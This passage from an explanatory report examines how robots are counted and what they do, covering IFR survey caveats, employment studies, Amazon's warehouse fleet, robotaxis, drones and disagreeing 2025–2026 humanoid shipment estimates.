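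These numbers are invented, but they show why large firms with long production runs buy most of the robots, and what would have to change for other firms to buy them too. If better software cut the cost of a changeover from $2,000 to $200, the smallest worthwhile run would fall from 5,000 parts to 500. The IFR argues that this is happening, with easier programming and integration "opening automation to new applications and customer groups". In his foreword to Müller's volume, Michael Scheuter, who chairs the IFR's committee of industrial robot suppliers, expects small and medium-sized companies in particular to benefit.

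So far there is little sign that robots are spreading to new kinds of customers. The IFR credited the American recovery of 2025 to the food industry and to customers outside manufacturing. Food companies' robot purchases did rise by 30% to about 3,000, but the roughly 700 extra robots were only around a sixth of the national increase. In China, the installation figures show that the growth of 2025 came from established customers. A better test would be the share of small firms with at least one robot, measured by the same survey over several years.

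### What robots do and what people still do

Most factory robots move things, for example by loading machines, packing or stacking pallets. This work, called handling, is the largest application in the IFR's statistics, ahead of welding and assembly. Smaller numbers of robots apply paint, glue and sealant, or cut and grind. In all of these jobs, the part is usually rigid and arrives in a known place, and the robot can repeat the same movement thousands of times in a row.

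In a car plant, robots do nearly all the welding in the body shop and most of the spraying in the paint shop, but people still do most of the work in final assembly. They route cables, fit carpets and seals, plug in connectors and reach into the car to fasten parts they can barely see. These tasks are hard to automate because cables and fabric change shape when touched, and a connector that doesn't quite fit has to be pushed in by feel. Sewing clothes has stayed manual for similar reasons. People also do repairs and maintenance and set up the robots, because no two of these jobs are quite the same.

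Robots are also only one form of automation, and often not the main one. The Census Bureau separately counts specialised equipment, meaning machines other than robots that carry out a set task automatically. A bottling line, for example, fills and caps thousands of bottles an hour without robots. Ten times as many American firms reported specialised equipment as reported robots. A country or industry with a low robot density may therefore still be highly automated.

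Robot density measures the number of robots per employee, not the share of tasks that robots perform. South Korea has about one robot for every nine manufacturing employees, but robots don't necessarily do a tenth of the work. One welding arm that runs for three shifts may do what several welders did, while another may sit idle most of the day until a slower machine finishes. Measuring the share of tasks would require listing the tasks in a sample of factories and recording who or what does each one. The IFR's statistics don't include this information.

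### What robots do to employment

In the 2023 survey, businesses that had adopted new technology, including robotics and AI, most often said that their number of workers had not changed, according to the Census Bureau's *Census Bureau's 2023 Annual Business Survey Provides Insight into Technology Adoption* (2025). The 2019 results were similar. Firms often adopted robots to automate tasks that workers had done, but the effect on employment was ambiguous. Demand for skills rose more clearly than the number of jobs did.

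Such answers leave out effects outside the firm. A company that buys robots may cut its costs, win orders and keep all its staff, while a competitor without robots loses those orders and lays people off. The competitor wouldn't attribute those layoffs to robots in a survey about its own technology. A firm also can't know how many people it would have hired without robots.

Economists have tried to measure these wider effects by comparing whole regions. The best-known estimate comes from *Robots and Jobs*, in which Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. Areas with more workers in industries that were adopting robots quickly were more exposed. An American industry might buy robots because of conditions at home that also affect jobs, so the researchers used the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe to isolate the effect of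 the technology. They found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

The United States has roughly 392,000 industrial robots and 160 million workers, or about 2.4 robots per thousand workers. If the estimate held for the entire stock, robots would have lowered the employment rate by about half a percentage point. That loss is small compared with the swings of an ordinary recession, but it is heavy in the car-making towns that bear most of it. The calculation also relies on extrapolating from a period that ended almost two decades ago.

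The result doesn't carry over to every country. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) used a similar design for Germany between 1994 and 2014 and found no effect on total employment. Manufacturing lost jobs in the exposed regions, but business services gained as many. Workers who already had factory jobs mostly stayed with their employer, often in a different occupation. The adjustment fell on young people, who had fewer new factory jobs open to them. Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States throughout this period, so the number of robots alone can't determine how many jobs disappear.

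More recent work follows individual firms and workers to show who gains and who loses. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2023), in *Robots and Workers*, linked records of Dutch employers and their employees from 2009 to 2020. Firms that adopted robots increased their output and the hours their staff worked, while competitors in the same industry did worse. Workers whose routine tasks a robot could do earned less and were less likely to be employed, while other workers gained. This fits both the American survey answers and the regional losses, because firms with robots can truthfully say that they have not shrunk even though some of their own workers and many of their rivals' are worse off.

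## How to count robots outside factories

Nobody publishes a worldwide stock of robots outside factories. The IFR counts what a sample of suppliers sells, a few large owners announce the size of their fleets, and aviation authorities register drones. Any total has to combine figures that measure different things, and it can be five million or well over sixty million, depending on which ones it includes.

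### What suppliers sold in 2025

Suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, according to the IFR's *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026). The full release, carried by LiveNews.co.nz, also covers surgical and consumer robots. The last column below gives 2024 sales, calculated from the growth rates.

| | Sold in 2025 | Growth | Implied sales in 2024 |
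|---|---|---|---|
| Professional service robots | almost 250,000 | 24% | about 202,000 |
| – of which transport and logistics | 117,500 | 21% | about 97,000 |
| Surgical robots | 8,400 | 57% | about 5,400 |
| Consumer robots | almost 34.2 million | 37% | about 25 million |

Consumers bought about 137 robots for every one that went to a professional user. Domestic robots, such as vacuum cleaners, lawn mowers and pool cleaners, made up 97% of consumer sales in 2024, according to the IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) on service robots. The companies in the sample sold 536 robots that care for people at home, such as robotic wheelchairs and feeding aids.

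Transport robots are the largest professional group, with 47% of sales. Most of them carry goods around warehouses, factories and hospitals, but the group also includes robots that bring food to restaurant tables. Hospitality comes second, mainly with machines that guide visitors or let people attend events remotely, and floor cleaning comes third. Professional robots outside transport and logistics grew by about 27% overall. The IFR's 7,000 or so full-size humanoids would make up less than 3% of the professional total even if that total included all of them.

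### What the growth rates can and cannot show

These figures come from 238 suppliers, which are only part of the industry, and the IFR warns against comparing editions. Readers easily ignore this warning because the yearly releases look like a series.

In each survey, the IFR asks companies for two years of sales. The 2025 survey, for example, covered 2023 and 2024, as Müller explains in the volume on service robots. The IFR can therefore calculate growth from one group of companies, but the next edition has a different group and produces a different figure for the same year. The 2024 edition used data from 298 suppliers and registered more than 205,000 professional robots sold in 2023, according to the IFR's *Sales of Service Robots up 30% Worldwide* (2024). A year later, the IFR registered 199,000 for 2024 and called this a rise of 9%. That is fewer than the earlier figure for 2023, but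 the companies in the newer sample must have sold only about 183,000 robots that year.

The size of the error varies a great deal:

| | Earlier edition | Later edition | Change between editions | Growth reported by the later edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional robots, 2023 to 2024 | 205,000 | 199,000 | −3% | +9% |
| Professional cleaning robots, 2023 to 2024 | 12,000 | 25,000 | +108% | +34% |
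| Medical robots, 2023 to 2024 | 6,100 | 16,700 | +174% | +91% |
| Professional robots, 2024 to 2025 | 199,000 | 250,000 | +26% | +24% |
| Consumer robots, 2024 to 2025 | 20.1 million | 34.2 million | +70% | +37% |

Calculating growth by comparing figures from two different editions happens to make little difference for professional robots in 2025, but it nearly doubles the growth rate for consumer robots. The latest edition implies that 25 million consumer robots were sold in 2024, whereas the previous one gave 20.1 million. The figure rose by almost five million even though the number of suppliers in the sample fell from 294 to 238. This is possible because one large maker of robot vacuums affects the total far more than dozens of start-ups, and 51 of the 294 suppliers had not yet sold anything.

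Staying within one edition avoids this error, but the growth rate of 24% still describes only the companies in the sample. If the companies outside it sold as many professional robots in 2024 as the sampled companies did, about 202,000, the whole market would have grown by only 7% if their sales then fell by 10%, and by 37% if their sales rose by 50%. Nobody knows how much of the market the missing companies hold. Müller shows that the 2025 sample resembled the known industry in its mix of regions, but this compares numbers of companies rather than sales, so a sample could match well and still lack the biggest seller.

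There is probably also some upward bias. A company that went bankrupt in 2025 is unlikely to fill in a survey in 2026, so its falling sales are missing from the figures for both years. The IFR also uses annual reports and other public sources, which may cover some of these companies but are more likely to cover large ones that are still in business.

Growth rates can be misleadingly high in small categories. Sales of inspection and maintenance robots rose by 2,476% in 2024, from about 110 to close to 2,800. One or two suppliers with a successful product could account for the whole increase.

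Suppliers sold at least 250,000 professional robots and 34 million consumer robots in 2025, and the companies in the sample sold many more than in 2024. The growth rate is not a reliable basis for estimating how quickly the industry will double. Professional sales would double in 3.2 years at 24% a year, but would take 8.0 years at the 9% reported in the previous edition. Industrial installations have a ten-year series that smooths out such swings, but the IFR advises against building one for service robots.

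Sales figures also leave out robots that suppliers rent to customers, an arrangement called "robots as a service". The IFR instead records the size of the rental fleet, which grew by 31% to more than 24,500 robots in 2024. Renting is already the dominant business model in the United States, according to the 2026 release. If more customers there switch from buying to renting, sales could fall while the number of robots at work rises.

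A company that builds robots for its own use may not appear in the sales figures. The IFR counted 8,927 professional service robots sold by suppliers from the Americas in 2023. That total can't include the warehouse robots Amazon makes for itself, because Amazon has deployed an average of about 77,000 a year since it entered the business in 2012.

### Amazon's million robots

Amazon has the largest documented robot fleet in the world. It announced its millionth robot on 30 June 2025, according to The Robot Report's *Amazon launches new AI foundation model, deploys 1 millionth robot* (2025). FreightWaves' *Amazon robots are on course to outnumber its human workers* reports that the robot went to a warehouse in Japan, one of more than 300 sites in the network. The newest figure is still only "more than a million". Scott Dresser, who runs Amazon's robotics business, gave it in an October 2026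 interview with Ars Technica, according to *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026) from the Chinese business outlet Huxiu.

Amazon claims in a post to its sellers, *One million robots now operating in fulfillment centers*, that more than a million robots are now at work. Some of the robots it has deployed since 2012 must have worn out, but Amazon hasn't published how many it has retired or how many it has of each type.

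Most of Amazon's million robots are carriers. In 2012 Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva, whose technology could automate warehouse work without robots having to grasp anything. A low vehicle drives under a set of shelves, lifts it and carries it to a workstation, where a person picks out the right item. This saves people a lot of walking. Hercules, a later model, is about 20 centimetres high and lifts about 567 kilograms, and Titan can lift twice as much.

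The IFR might not call all of Amazon's machines robots. BTW Media warns that Amazon's total combines machines with very different jobs and degrees of independence, and it describes Hercules as following a structured grid. Hercules reads codes on the floor and gets its route from central software. Under the IFR's rule on carriers that follow markers, much of Amazon's robot fleet, the world's largest, could therefore count as "robotic devices".

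Robots that handle goods directly are much rarer. Dresser put the number of arms that can grasp products or packages in the thousands, so they make up less than 1% of the fleet. Amazon expected to more than double their number in 2026. The main ones do quite different jobs:

- Robin uses suction cups to lift sealed packages from a jumbled pile and set them on a carrier. In 2023 the Robin arms handled up to six million packages a day, according to Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023), in *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation*.
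- Sparrow handles unpacked products. In the Sequoia storage system, a person takes the ordered items from a container, and Sparrow then gathers what is left so that full containers go back into storage.
- Vulcan has force sensors and works on fabric shelves, where it stows and picks items in the highest and lowest rows. The top row is about 2.4 metres up, and people otherwise need a ladder to reach it.

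Robin's results show that a high success rate can still leave many failures. In a production test, the best hand-written rules for choosing a package succeeded in 92.28% of attempts, and a model trained on past picks succeeded in 93.73%, with about 1.16 million attempts for each method. At six million picks a day, that gain of 1.45 percentage points would prevent about 87,000 failures. Roughly 376,000 a day would remain, though an arm can presumably try many of those packages again.

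Vulcan's task is harder because the items lie packed together behind elastic bands. Huxiu gives figures from a paper by the Vulcan picking team, which recorded 6,561 requests between January and March 2025, all already selected by software as suitable for the robot. Vulcan attempted 5,157 picks and succeeded in 4,690, which is 90.9% of attempts but only 71.5% of all requests.

Vulcan completed about 715 of every 1,000 requests. It gave up on about 194 before reaching for the item, because it could not deal with the band or find a safe way to grip the item. Each time, a carrier had to take the whole shelf to a person at another workstation, and the researchers warned that these extra journeys could add to congestion. Stowing has a similar weak point. *Stow* (2025) analyses 100,000 attempts by a stowing robot in a large e-commerce warehouse. The robot did well when it put items into free space,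 but less well when it first had to push other items aside.

People therefore still pick from the middle rows, handle awkward items and finish what the arms can't. Vulcan's figures come from its first months in service and may have improved since. Dresser expects Amazon to use the robot more widely in 2027.

New machines don't always stay in use, either. Amazon presented Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms, in October 2025, and *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) described it as one of the company's newest technologies. According to a note added to that page in February 2026, Amazon no longer uses Blue Jay in its operations. Amazon had listed it among its million working robots in its post to sellers.

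Newspapers have often compared Amazon's million robots with its 1.56 million employees. The Independent's *Amazon Optimus Prime!* reported that the company expected to have as many robots as human staff in its warehouses by the end of the following year. Equal numbers would mean little, because most of the robots are vehicles that carry shelves. The same article reports that robots assist in about 75% of Amazon's deliveries. A delivery counts if a robot carried the item's shelf across the warehouse floor, even if people did everything else.

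### Amazon's plans for hiring

In October 2025 the New York Times described internal Amazon plans that contain a different 75% figure. The company's robotics team aimed to automate 75% of operations, according to Fortune's (2025) summary of the story. According to the plans, by 2027 Amazon could avoid hiring more than 160,000 people it would otherwise need in the United States, which would save about 30 cents on each item picked, packed and delivered. Amazon expected to sell twice as many products by 2033, and the Times reported that it would by then have avoided hiring more than 600,000 people.

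The 600,000 are jobs that Amazon would never create rather than layoffs, so "Amazon will replace 600,000 workers" misstates the plan. Amazon employs almost 1.2 million people in the United States. Without the plan, it would need about 1.8 million to handle twice the volume. With the plan, it could handle that volume with a third fewer workers, which would keep its workforce about as large as it is now. People who would have applied for the additional jobs would still lose that opportunity.

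Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete, reflected one team's view and did not represent its overall hiring strategy. It added that it planned to hire 250,000 people for the holiday season. Seasonal hiring is weak evidence about staffing in 2033, but the objection about one team is partly convincing, because a robotics department has an incentive to promise large savings. Tye Brady, chief technologist of Amazon's robotics business, had earlier told Fortune (2025) that the battle of robots against humans in its warehouses was a "myth" and that the company builds machines "to extend human capacity". His statement is compatible with the documents because warehouse workers leave often, so a company can keep everyone who wants to stay and still need far fewer people a few years later.

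The plan has some basis in practice. The Times reported that a warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, with about a thousand robots needed a quarter fewer workers than it would have without automation. Amazon is unlikely to repeat this across its network by 2027 if the savings depend on arms like Vulcan, which will only then come into wider use. Better carriers and storage systems could deliver part of the savings sooner. The number of packages handled per warehouse employee is a better measure of the savings than the number of robots, which could double without much effect on hiring.

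### Driverless taxis

The IFR doesn't count driverless taxis, leaving them to the car industry, so the figures come from the operators. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has by far the largest American fleet. In February 2026 it told Senator Ed Markey that it had about 3,000 vehicles and provided more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about 19 rides per vehicle per day. Tesla and Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, ran much smaller services at the time.

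China has three large robotaxi operators. Baidu's Apollo Go had more than 1,000 vehicles in 2025 and provided 3.1 million rides with no one at the wheel in the third quarter of that year, about 240,000 a week. Pony.ai had about 1,160 vehicles at the end of 2025, and WeRide had slightly more than 1,000 in January 2026. Some of these vehicles operate outside China, particularly in the Gulf states. Including Waymo's vehicles, the world fleet was about 6,000 at the start of 2026. All the operators planned to expand quickly that year, so this total is a minimum for late 2026.

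Operators also differ in what they count. A fleet may include cars still being tested with an employee on board, cars in storage, and cars that carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. The number of rides is a better measure of useful work than the number of vehicles, as long as the operator separates fully driverless rides from supervised ones, as Baidu does.

Driverless taxis still depend on remote workers, though less directly than teleoperated robots do. When a Waymo car encounters something it can't interpret, such as an improvised road closure, it sends a question to a remote assistant. The assistant looks at the camera images and answers or suggests a route, while the car's software continues to drive. Waymo told Senator Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time, or one for every 43 vehicles. Pony.ai reported a ratio of about one to 20 in 2025.

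If each of those 70 assistants had to steer a car continuously, they could keep only 70 of the 3,000 cars on the road, so the software must do nearly all of the driving. But the ratio holds only while requests for help are rare and come at different times, so a fleet that is highly autonomous on an average day can still have too few assistants when many cars need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Many Waymo cars sent requests for confirmation at the dark junctions at the same time, the answers came late, and cars stood still in the street.

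The total would be far larger if it included the millions of ordinary cars that can steer and brake by themselves. They don't belong with the taxis, because a driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

### Civilian drones

Aviation registers give the best available counts of civilian drones. The US Federal Aviation Administration had a little over 800,000 on its register in 2025, and China's aviation regulator had about 2.2 million at the end of 2024.

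The American and Chinese registers follow different rules. An American hobbyist registers once, and that registration covers every drone they own. Hobby drones under 250 grams need no registration, and manufacturers design popular models to weigh 249 grams. China requires owners to register even the smallest drones. The American figure is therefore too low as a count of drones, and the gap between the countries is smaller than it looks. Registers can also include drones that no longer exist, because a lost or destroyed drone may stay listed until its entry expires.

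Most of these drones have a human pilot who decides where they go. Software holds the drone steady in the wind, stops it before it hits a wall and brings it home if the radio link fails. A drone that someone steers throughout is hard to call a robot under ISO's definition, though a drone comes closer while it is flying itself home.

Farm drones have a better claim to be counted as robots. The operator marks the edges of a field, and the drone works out its path, flies it and sprays. The Chinese manufacturer DJI estimated that about 400,000 of its farm drones were in use worldwide at the end of 2024. The IFR recorded fewer than 19,500 sales of agricultural robots that year, but its figures generally leave out flying machines. They therefore miss the most common type of farm robot and make robots in the fields look rarer than they are.

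### Military drones

Military drones are the hardest to count, because armies keep their inventories secret and use up many drones within days. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, after more than 1.5 million in 2024. President Putin said Russia produced more than 1.5 million drones in 2024, though both governments have reasons to exaggerate.

These numbers measure a flow of drones. The stock at any moment is much smaller because an attack drone flies once and explodes. If an army receives 12,000 a day and keeps each for an average of 30 days before using it, it has about 360,000 at any moment, although it buys more than four million a year. Counting a year's purchases as "drones in service" would overstate the stock twelvefold.

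A count of drones doesn't show how much AI controls them, because the word "drone" covers machines that are controlled in different ways. Most small attack drones are remotely piloted. The pilot sees through the drone's camera using goggles and steers it into the target by radio or through a thin optical fibre that unrolls behind it. Long-range drones such as the Iranian-designed Shahed, of which Russia launched tens of thousands in 2025, mostly fly to coordinates entered before take-off. Nobody pilots them in flight, but the basic model can't recognise objects.

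Some drones do have autonomous functions in the stricter sense. The most common is terminal guidance, in which the pilot still picks the target on the screen, but an image-recognition system steers the drone through the last few hundred metres, even if jamming cuts the radio link. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, 2025), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimates that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. This would explain why both armies want more of it.

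Such systems were still a small minority in 2025. The American-German company Auterion agreed to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of that year, enough for less than 1% of the 4.5 million drones that Ukraine planned to buy. Other suppliers sold similar systems, so the true share was higher, but no army publishes it. The share may have risen considerably in 2026, because the kits are small and cheap enough to fit to existing designs. The total number of drones therefore can't be used to estimate how many can find or follow a target by themselves.

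### How many robots are there?

The table below adds one category at a time. It lists machines in use separately from yearly sales, because adding this year's robot vacuum sales to the stock of factory arms would give a meaningless total. The first row uses the IFR's stock of factory robots. The figures' dates differ by up to two years, and some machines appear twice, such as an industrial arm in one of Amazon's warehouses.

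| Category added | In use | Total in use so far | Sold, installed or bought in a year | Yearly total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots (2025) | 5 million | 5 million | 603,000 | 0.60 million |
| Amazon's fleet (October 2026) | over 1 million | 6 million | no figure | 0.60 million |
| Professional service robots (2025) | no figure | 6 million | almost 250,000 | 0.85 million |
| Surgical robots (2025) | no figure | 6 million | 8,400 | 0.86 million |
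| Driverless taxis (early 2026) | about 6,000 | 6 million | no figure | 0.86 million |
| Registered civilian drones, US and China (2024–2025) | about 3 million | 9 million | no figure | 0.86 million |
| Consumer robots (2025) | no figure | 9 million | 34.2 million | 35.1 million |
| Small attack drones, Ukraine's planned purchases (2025) | no figure | 9 million | 4.5 million | 39.6 million |

The largest gap in the stock column is consumer robots. By the latest edition's figures, people bought about 59 million in 2024 and 2025 together. If nearly all still work, the total in use is at least 68 million, and most of the world's robots are household appliances.

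## How to read the conflicting counts of humanoid robots

Humanoid robots barely affect these totals, but their counts disagree more than those for any other type of robot. For 2025 the IFR reports about 7,000 sold. The market research firm Omdia estimates that makers shipped more than 13,000, according to *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026). Its competitor IDC puts shipments at about 18,000, according to CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster. A third firm, Counterpoint Research, counts 16,000 installations in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026). The research institute Epoch AI estimates production at roughly 16,000 in *How fast could robot production scale up*.

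| Counter | 2025 | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| IFR | about 7,000 | Sales of robots taller than 140 cm for industrial and professional use |
| Omdia | over 13,000 | Shipments |
| Counterpoint Research | 16,000 | Installations |
| Epoch AI | about 16,000 | Production |
| IDC | about 18,000 | Shipments |

Some headlines give a much larger figure. Smart Analytics Global's *Humanoid and Quadruped Robot Shipments to Grow 73% CAGR Through 2030* puts 2025 shipments at nearly 53,000, but that total includes four-legged robots, which outsell humanoids.

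### Why the 2025 totals differ

Height probably explains most of the gap between the IFR's count and the others. The IFR asked makers about robots both above and below 140 centimetres on its *Humanoid Robot Survey* form, but the published 7,000 covers only the taller ones. Most humanoids are shorter. AgiBot, a Shanghai start-up, shipped about 5,200 in 2025 by IDC's count, and only 1,300 of them were full-size. Unitree, the other large maker, mainly sells the G1, which is about 130 centimetres tall.

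Suppose IDC counted 5,000 Unitree humanoids, 4,500 of them short. Subtracting those 4,500 and AgiBot's 3,900 smaller models from 18,000 leaves 9,600. The remaining gap of 2,600 could consist of consumer models, short robots from other makers, and sales by companies that didn't answer the IFR's survey.

This subtraction may remove too many robots, because IDC seems to classify wheeled humanoids separately. Full-size models had the largest share of humanoid revenue in 2025, at 41.6%, so IDC must use at least three classes. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) also lists wheeled humanoids separately from full-size ones that walk. So some of AgiBot's 3,900 other robots may be wheeled machines tall enough for the IFR, which accepts legs or wheels. Nobody has published the number of wheeled robots in each total.

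Counts of Unitree's humanoids differ depending on whether they cover robots made, delivered or sold. Unitree (2026) said it made more than 6,500 humanoids in 2025 and delivered more than 5,500 to customers. Both figures exclude its wheeled two-armed robots, and the company advised against adding different types of robot together. Its prospectus gives 5,632 humanoids sold from 2023 to 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* gives sales of 5 in 2023 and 410 in 2024, which leaves about 5,200 for 2025. That is some 300 fewer than the company said it delivered, perhaps because accountants record some sales after delivery.

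The difference between production and shipments can't explain every gap, however. Epoch AI's estimate of production is lower than IDC's estimate of shipments, even though makers had few robots left over from 2024 to ship. Either the two used different definitions or at least one estimate is wrong.

Outside estimates can be far off, even for one of the two largest companies in the market. In January 2026, Unitree said it had shipped more than 5,500 humanoid robots in 2025. Omdia had earlier estimated around 4,200, Shen reports in *Unitree says 2025 humanoid robot shipments topped 5,500, beating forecasts*. Counterpoint gave Unitree 27% of 16,000 installations, or about 4,300. Both estimates were more than a fifth too low. Estimates for small private makers are unlikely to be better, and China has more than 140 humanoid manufacturers.

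Company figures and research estimates aren't always independent, so finding the same number in both doesn't necessarily confirm it. AgiBot, for example, cited the research firm Counterpoint when it announced that it had shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

### What the IFR's 7,000 robots do

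The IFR's release, as carried by LiveNews.co.nz, describes the 7,000 humanoids as intended for commercial and professional uses "beyond R&D and entertainment". But Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) reports that the IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, said many humanoids sold in 2025 were not doing productive work. Their buyers were research institutions and companies that use the robots to generate data for improving AI models.

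Both statements can be true if the release describes what makers designed the robots for and Bieller describes how buyers used them. A maker may sell a warehouse robot to a university laboratory and still report it as a professional model. Bieller may also have meant all humanoids, including the short ones excluded from the 7,000.

The survey form makes the figure harder to interpret. As with factory robots, the IFR prefers makers to report installations but accepts shipments. The form defines an installation as the start of productive operation at the customer's site, so if many of the 7,000 robots do no productive work, makers must often have reported shipments. The form's criteria also include autonomous operation without teleoperation, which is hard to reconcile with the frequent teleoperation described in the release. Makers may have counted robots that can work without teleoperation,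 whether or not they do so at the customer's site.

The 7,000 is therefore best read as the number of tall humanoids that the responding companies sold to professional customers. Fewer than that must be at work. The research firm Interact Analysis estimated that only about 10% of the humanoids made in 2025 went into real-world use.

### The counts for 2026

The gap between counts has widened in 2026. For the first half of the year, Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 shipments (TechRepublic, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*, 2026), Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000, and IDC counted nearly 25,000 (Koetsier, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, 2026).

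The Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, a Chinese industry group, claims more than 30,000 humanoid robots for Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). An industry report released at the World Robot Conference in Beijing gives a higher figure for China, more than 40,000, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *2026 World Robot Conference Concludes* (2026).

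Splitting the three research firms' totals by maker shows where the firms disagree. The row for other makers is each firm's total minus the counts for the two largest makers, and Counterpoint's total is calculated from AgiBot's 43.1% share.

| First half of 2026 | Smart Analytics Global | Counterpoint | IDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 8,400 | 9,700 | over 8,600 |
| Unitree | 5,900 | over 7,000 | about 5,000 |
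| All other makers | 4,800 | about 5,800 | about 11,000 |
| Total | 19,100 | about 22,500 | nearly 25,000 |

Of the three firms, IDC reports the highest total but the lowest figure for Unitree. Its total is higher because it counts about twice as many robots from the smaller makers as the other two do. IDC may track more companies or count more kinds of machine as humanoids.

For either Chinese total to be right, small makers would have to have shipped many more robots. If Counterpoint is right about AgiBot and Unitree, other Chinese companies would have had to ship more than 13,000 robots to reach 30,000, and more than 23,000 to reach 40,000. With about 140 companies, that averages roughly 95 or 165 each. Those averages are possible, especially if the totals include cheap small models. But neither total comes with a published definition, and industry groups have an interest in a large number.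 The research firms' range of 19,000 to 25,000 is safer to quote.

Growth rates vary even more than totals. Smart Analytics Global reports a rise of 272% on the first half of 2025, Counterpoint nearly 300% and IDC 432%. IDC's rate implies only about 4,700 shipments in the first half of 2025, so about 13,300 of its 18,000 for that year came in the second half. Shipments in early 2026 were about 88% higher than in that second half. That is still very fast growth, but the 432% figure mostly reflects growth during 2025.

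Makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, bringing Counterpoint's total for the year so far to more than 38,000, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). That is more than twice Counterpoint's count for all of 2025.

### Who makes them, and at what price

Chinese companies made 95% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 by IDC's count and more than 97% by Smart Analytics Global's. After AgiBot and Unitree, Counterpoint ranks Galbot third with more than 1,100 robots, UBTech fourth with about 1,000 and Leju fifth with 650. Galbot's robots work in unstaffed pharmacies, among other places, while UBTech sells mainly to car and electronics manufacturers.

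American makers are far behind. Omdia estimates that Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025, while Counterpoint gave Tesla nearly 5% of that year's installations, or almost 800 robots. Omdia and Counterpoint may have treated Tesla's own use differently, since Tesla was building its Optimus robots for itself and had not put them on sale. Morgan Stanley's forecasts for China cover only sales to outside customers and exclude internal use, prototypes and trials before an order, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026).

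Prices differ by a factor of more than sixty, which is another reason to be careful with totals. Bumi, a small humanoid from the Chinese company Noetix, costs less than $1,600 and is meant for interaction rather than work. EngineAI, based in Shenzhen, sells a basic full-size model for about $26,600, and Matrix Robotics charges around $99,000 for a 1.7-metre robot with hands capable of fine movements. A count that weights these robots equally is a poor measure of how much work they could do.

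Unitree's average price fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025, while its profit margin rose to nearly 60%, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*. The price fell partly because Unitree sold only the full-size H1 in 2023 and added the smaller G1 in 2024.

IDC's average price also fell, from around $37,000 in the first half of 2025 to just under $30,000 a year later. Koetsier takes this as a sign that humanoids are becoming more affordable, but the average doesn't show whether any given model became cheaper, and IDC's totals suggest that it didn't fall steadily. IDC put 2025 revenue at about $440 million. The first half accounted for roughly $174 million (4,700 robots at $37,000), which leaves $266 million for the 13,300 robots in the second half, or about $20,000 each. If IDC used the same definitions throughout, the average then rose by almost half in early 2026, probably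 because buyers chose larger or more capable models.

### Who buys them

Chinese customers bought about 78% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 according to IDC, and more than 85% according to Smart Analytics Global. Exporting humanoids to the United States may become harder, because recent American rules generally bar new foreign-made models of advanced robots from the market.

The Chinese state is an important customer. Morgan Stanley told the Associated Press, as Chan reports, that many of China's orders in 2025, worth more than 2 billion yuan ($295 million), came from state-owned enterprises that wanted humanoids for power plants, data centres and entertainment. Public bodies also pay for projects that collect training data, in which people guide robots through tasks so that AI models can learn from the recordings. *Consumer market may drive humanoid robot volumes* (Chen,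 2026) gives these projects and consumer demand as two reasons to expect faster growth in 2026. High sales to these projects are weak evidence of what today's robots can do, because the buyers want them to help develop better ones.

Research and education accounted for 73.6% of Unitree's humanoid revenue, according to its prospectus. Across the industry, IDC found that more than 85% of humanoids in 2025 went to performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Entertainment and commercial performances were the largest group, and manufacturing and warehousing came last.

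### Did 70% go to industrial and commercial users?

Smart Analytics Global reported that more than 70% of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 were for industrial and commercial use, up from about 50% a year earlier. TechRepublic introduced the figure by writing that humanoids "are starting to clock in for work". The other two firms' breakdowns for the same six months are very different.

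| Use, first half of 2026 | Share of shipments |
|---|---|
| **Counterpoint** | |
| Entertainment, performance, data production and research | over 60% |
| Service and guidance | about 19% |
| Manufacturing | 13% |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% |
| **IDC** | |
| Laboratories, classrooms, exhibitions and government data centres | about 69% |
| Everything else, including industry, shops and tourism | about 31% |

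By Counterpoint's figures, factories and warehouses together took 18% of shipments, or about 4,000 robots. Adding service and guidance brings the share to 37%, about half of the 70% that Smart Analytics Global reports as commercial. Reaching 70% would require counting more than half of the entertainment, data and research group as commercial.

This classification has some basis. A company that rents out dancing robots for shopping-centre openings is a commercial customer, and AgiBot's small X2 is popular in that business. A car supplier that buys a humanoid to record training data is an industrial customer. The 70% figure may therefore be accurate about who bought the robots, but it is misleading about the work they do.

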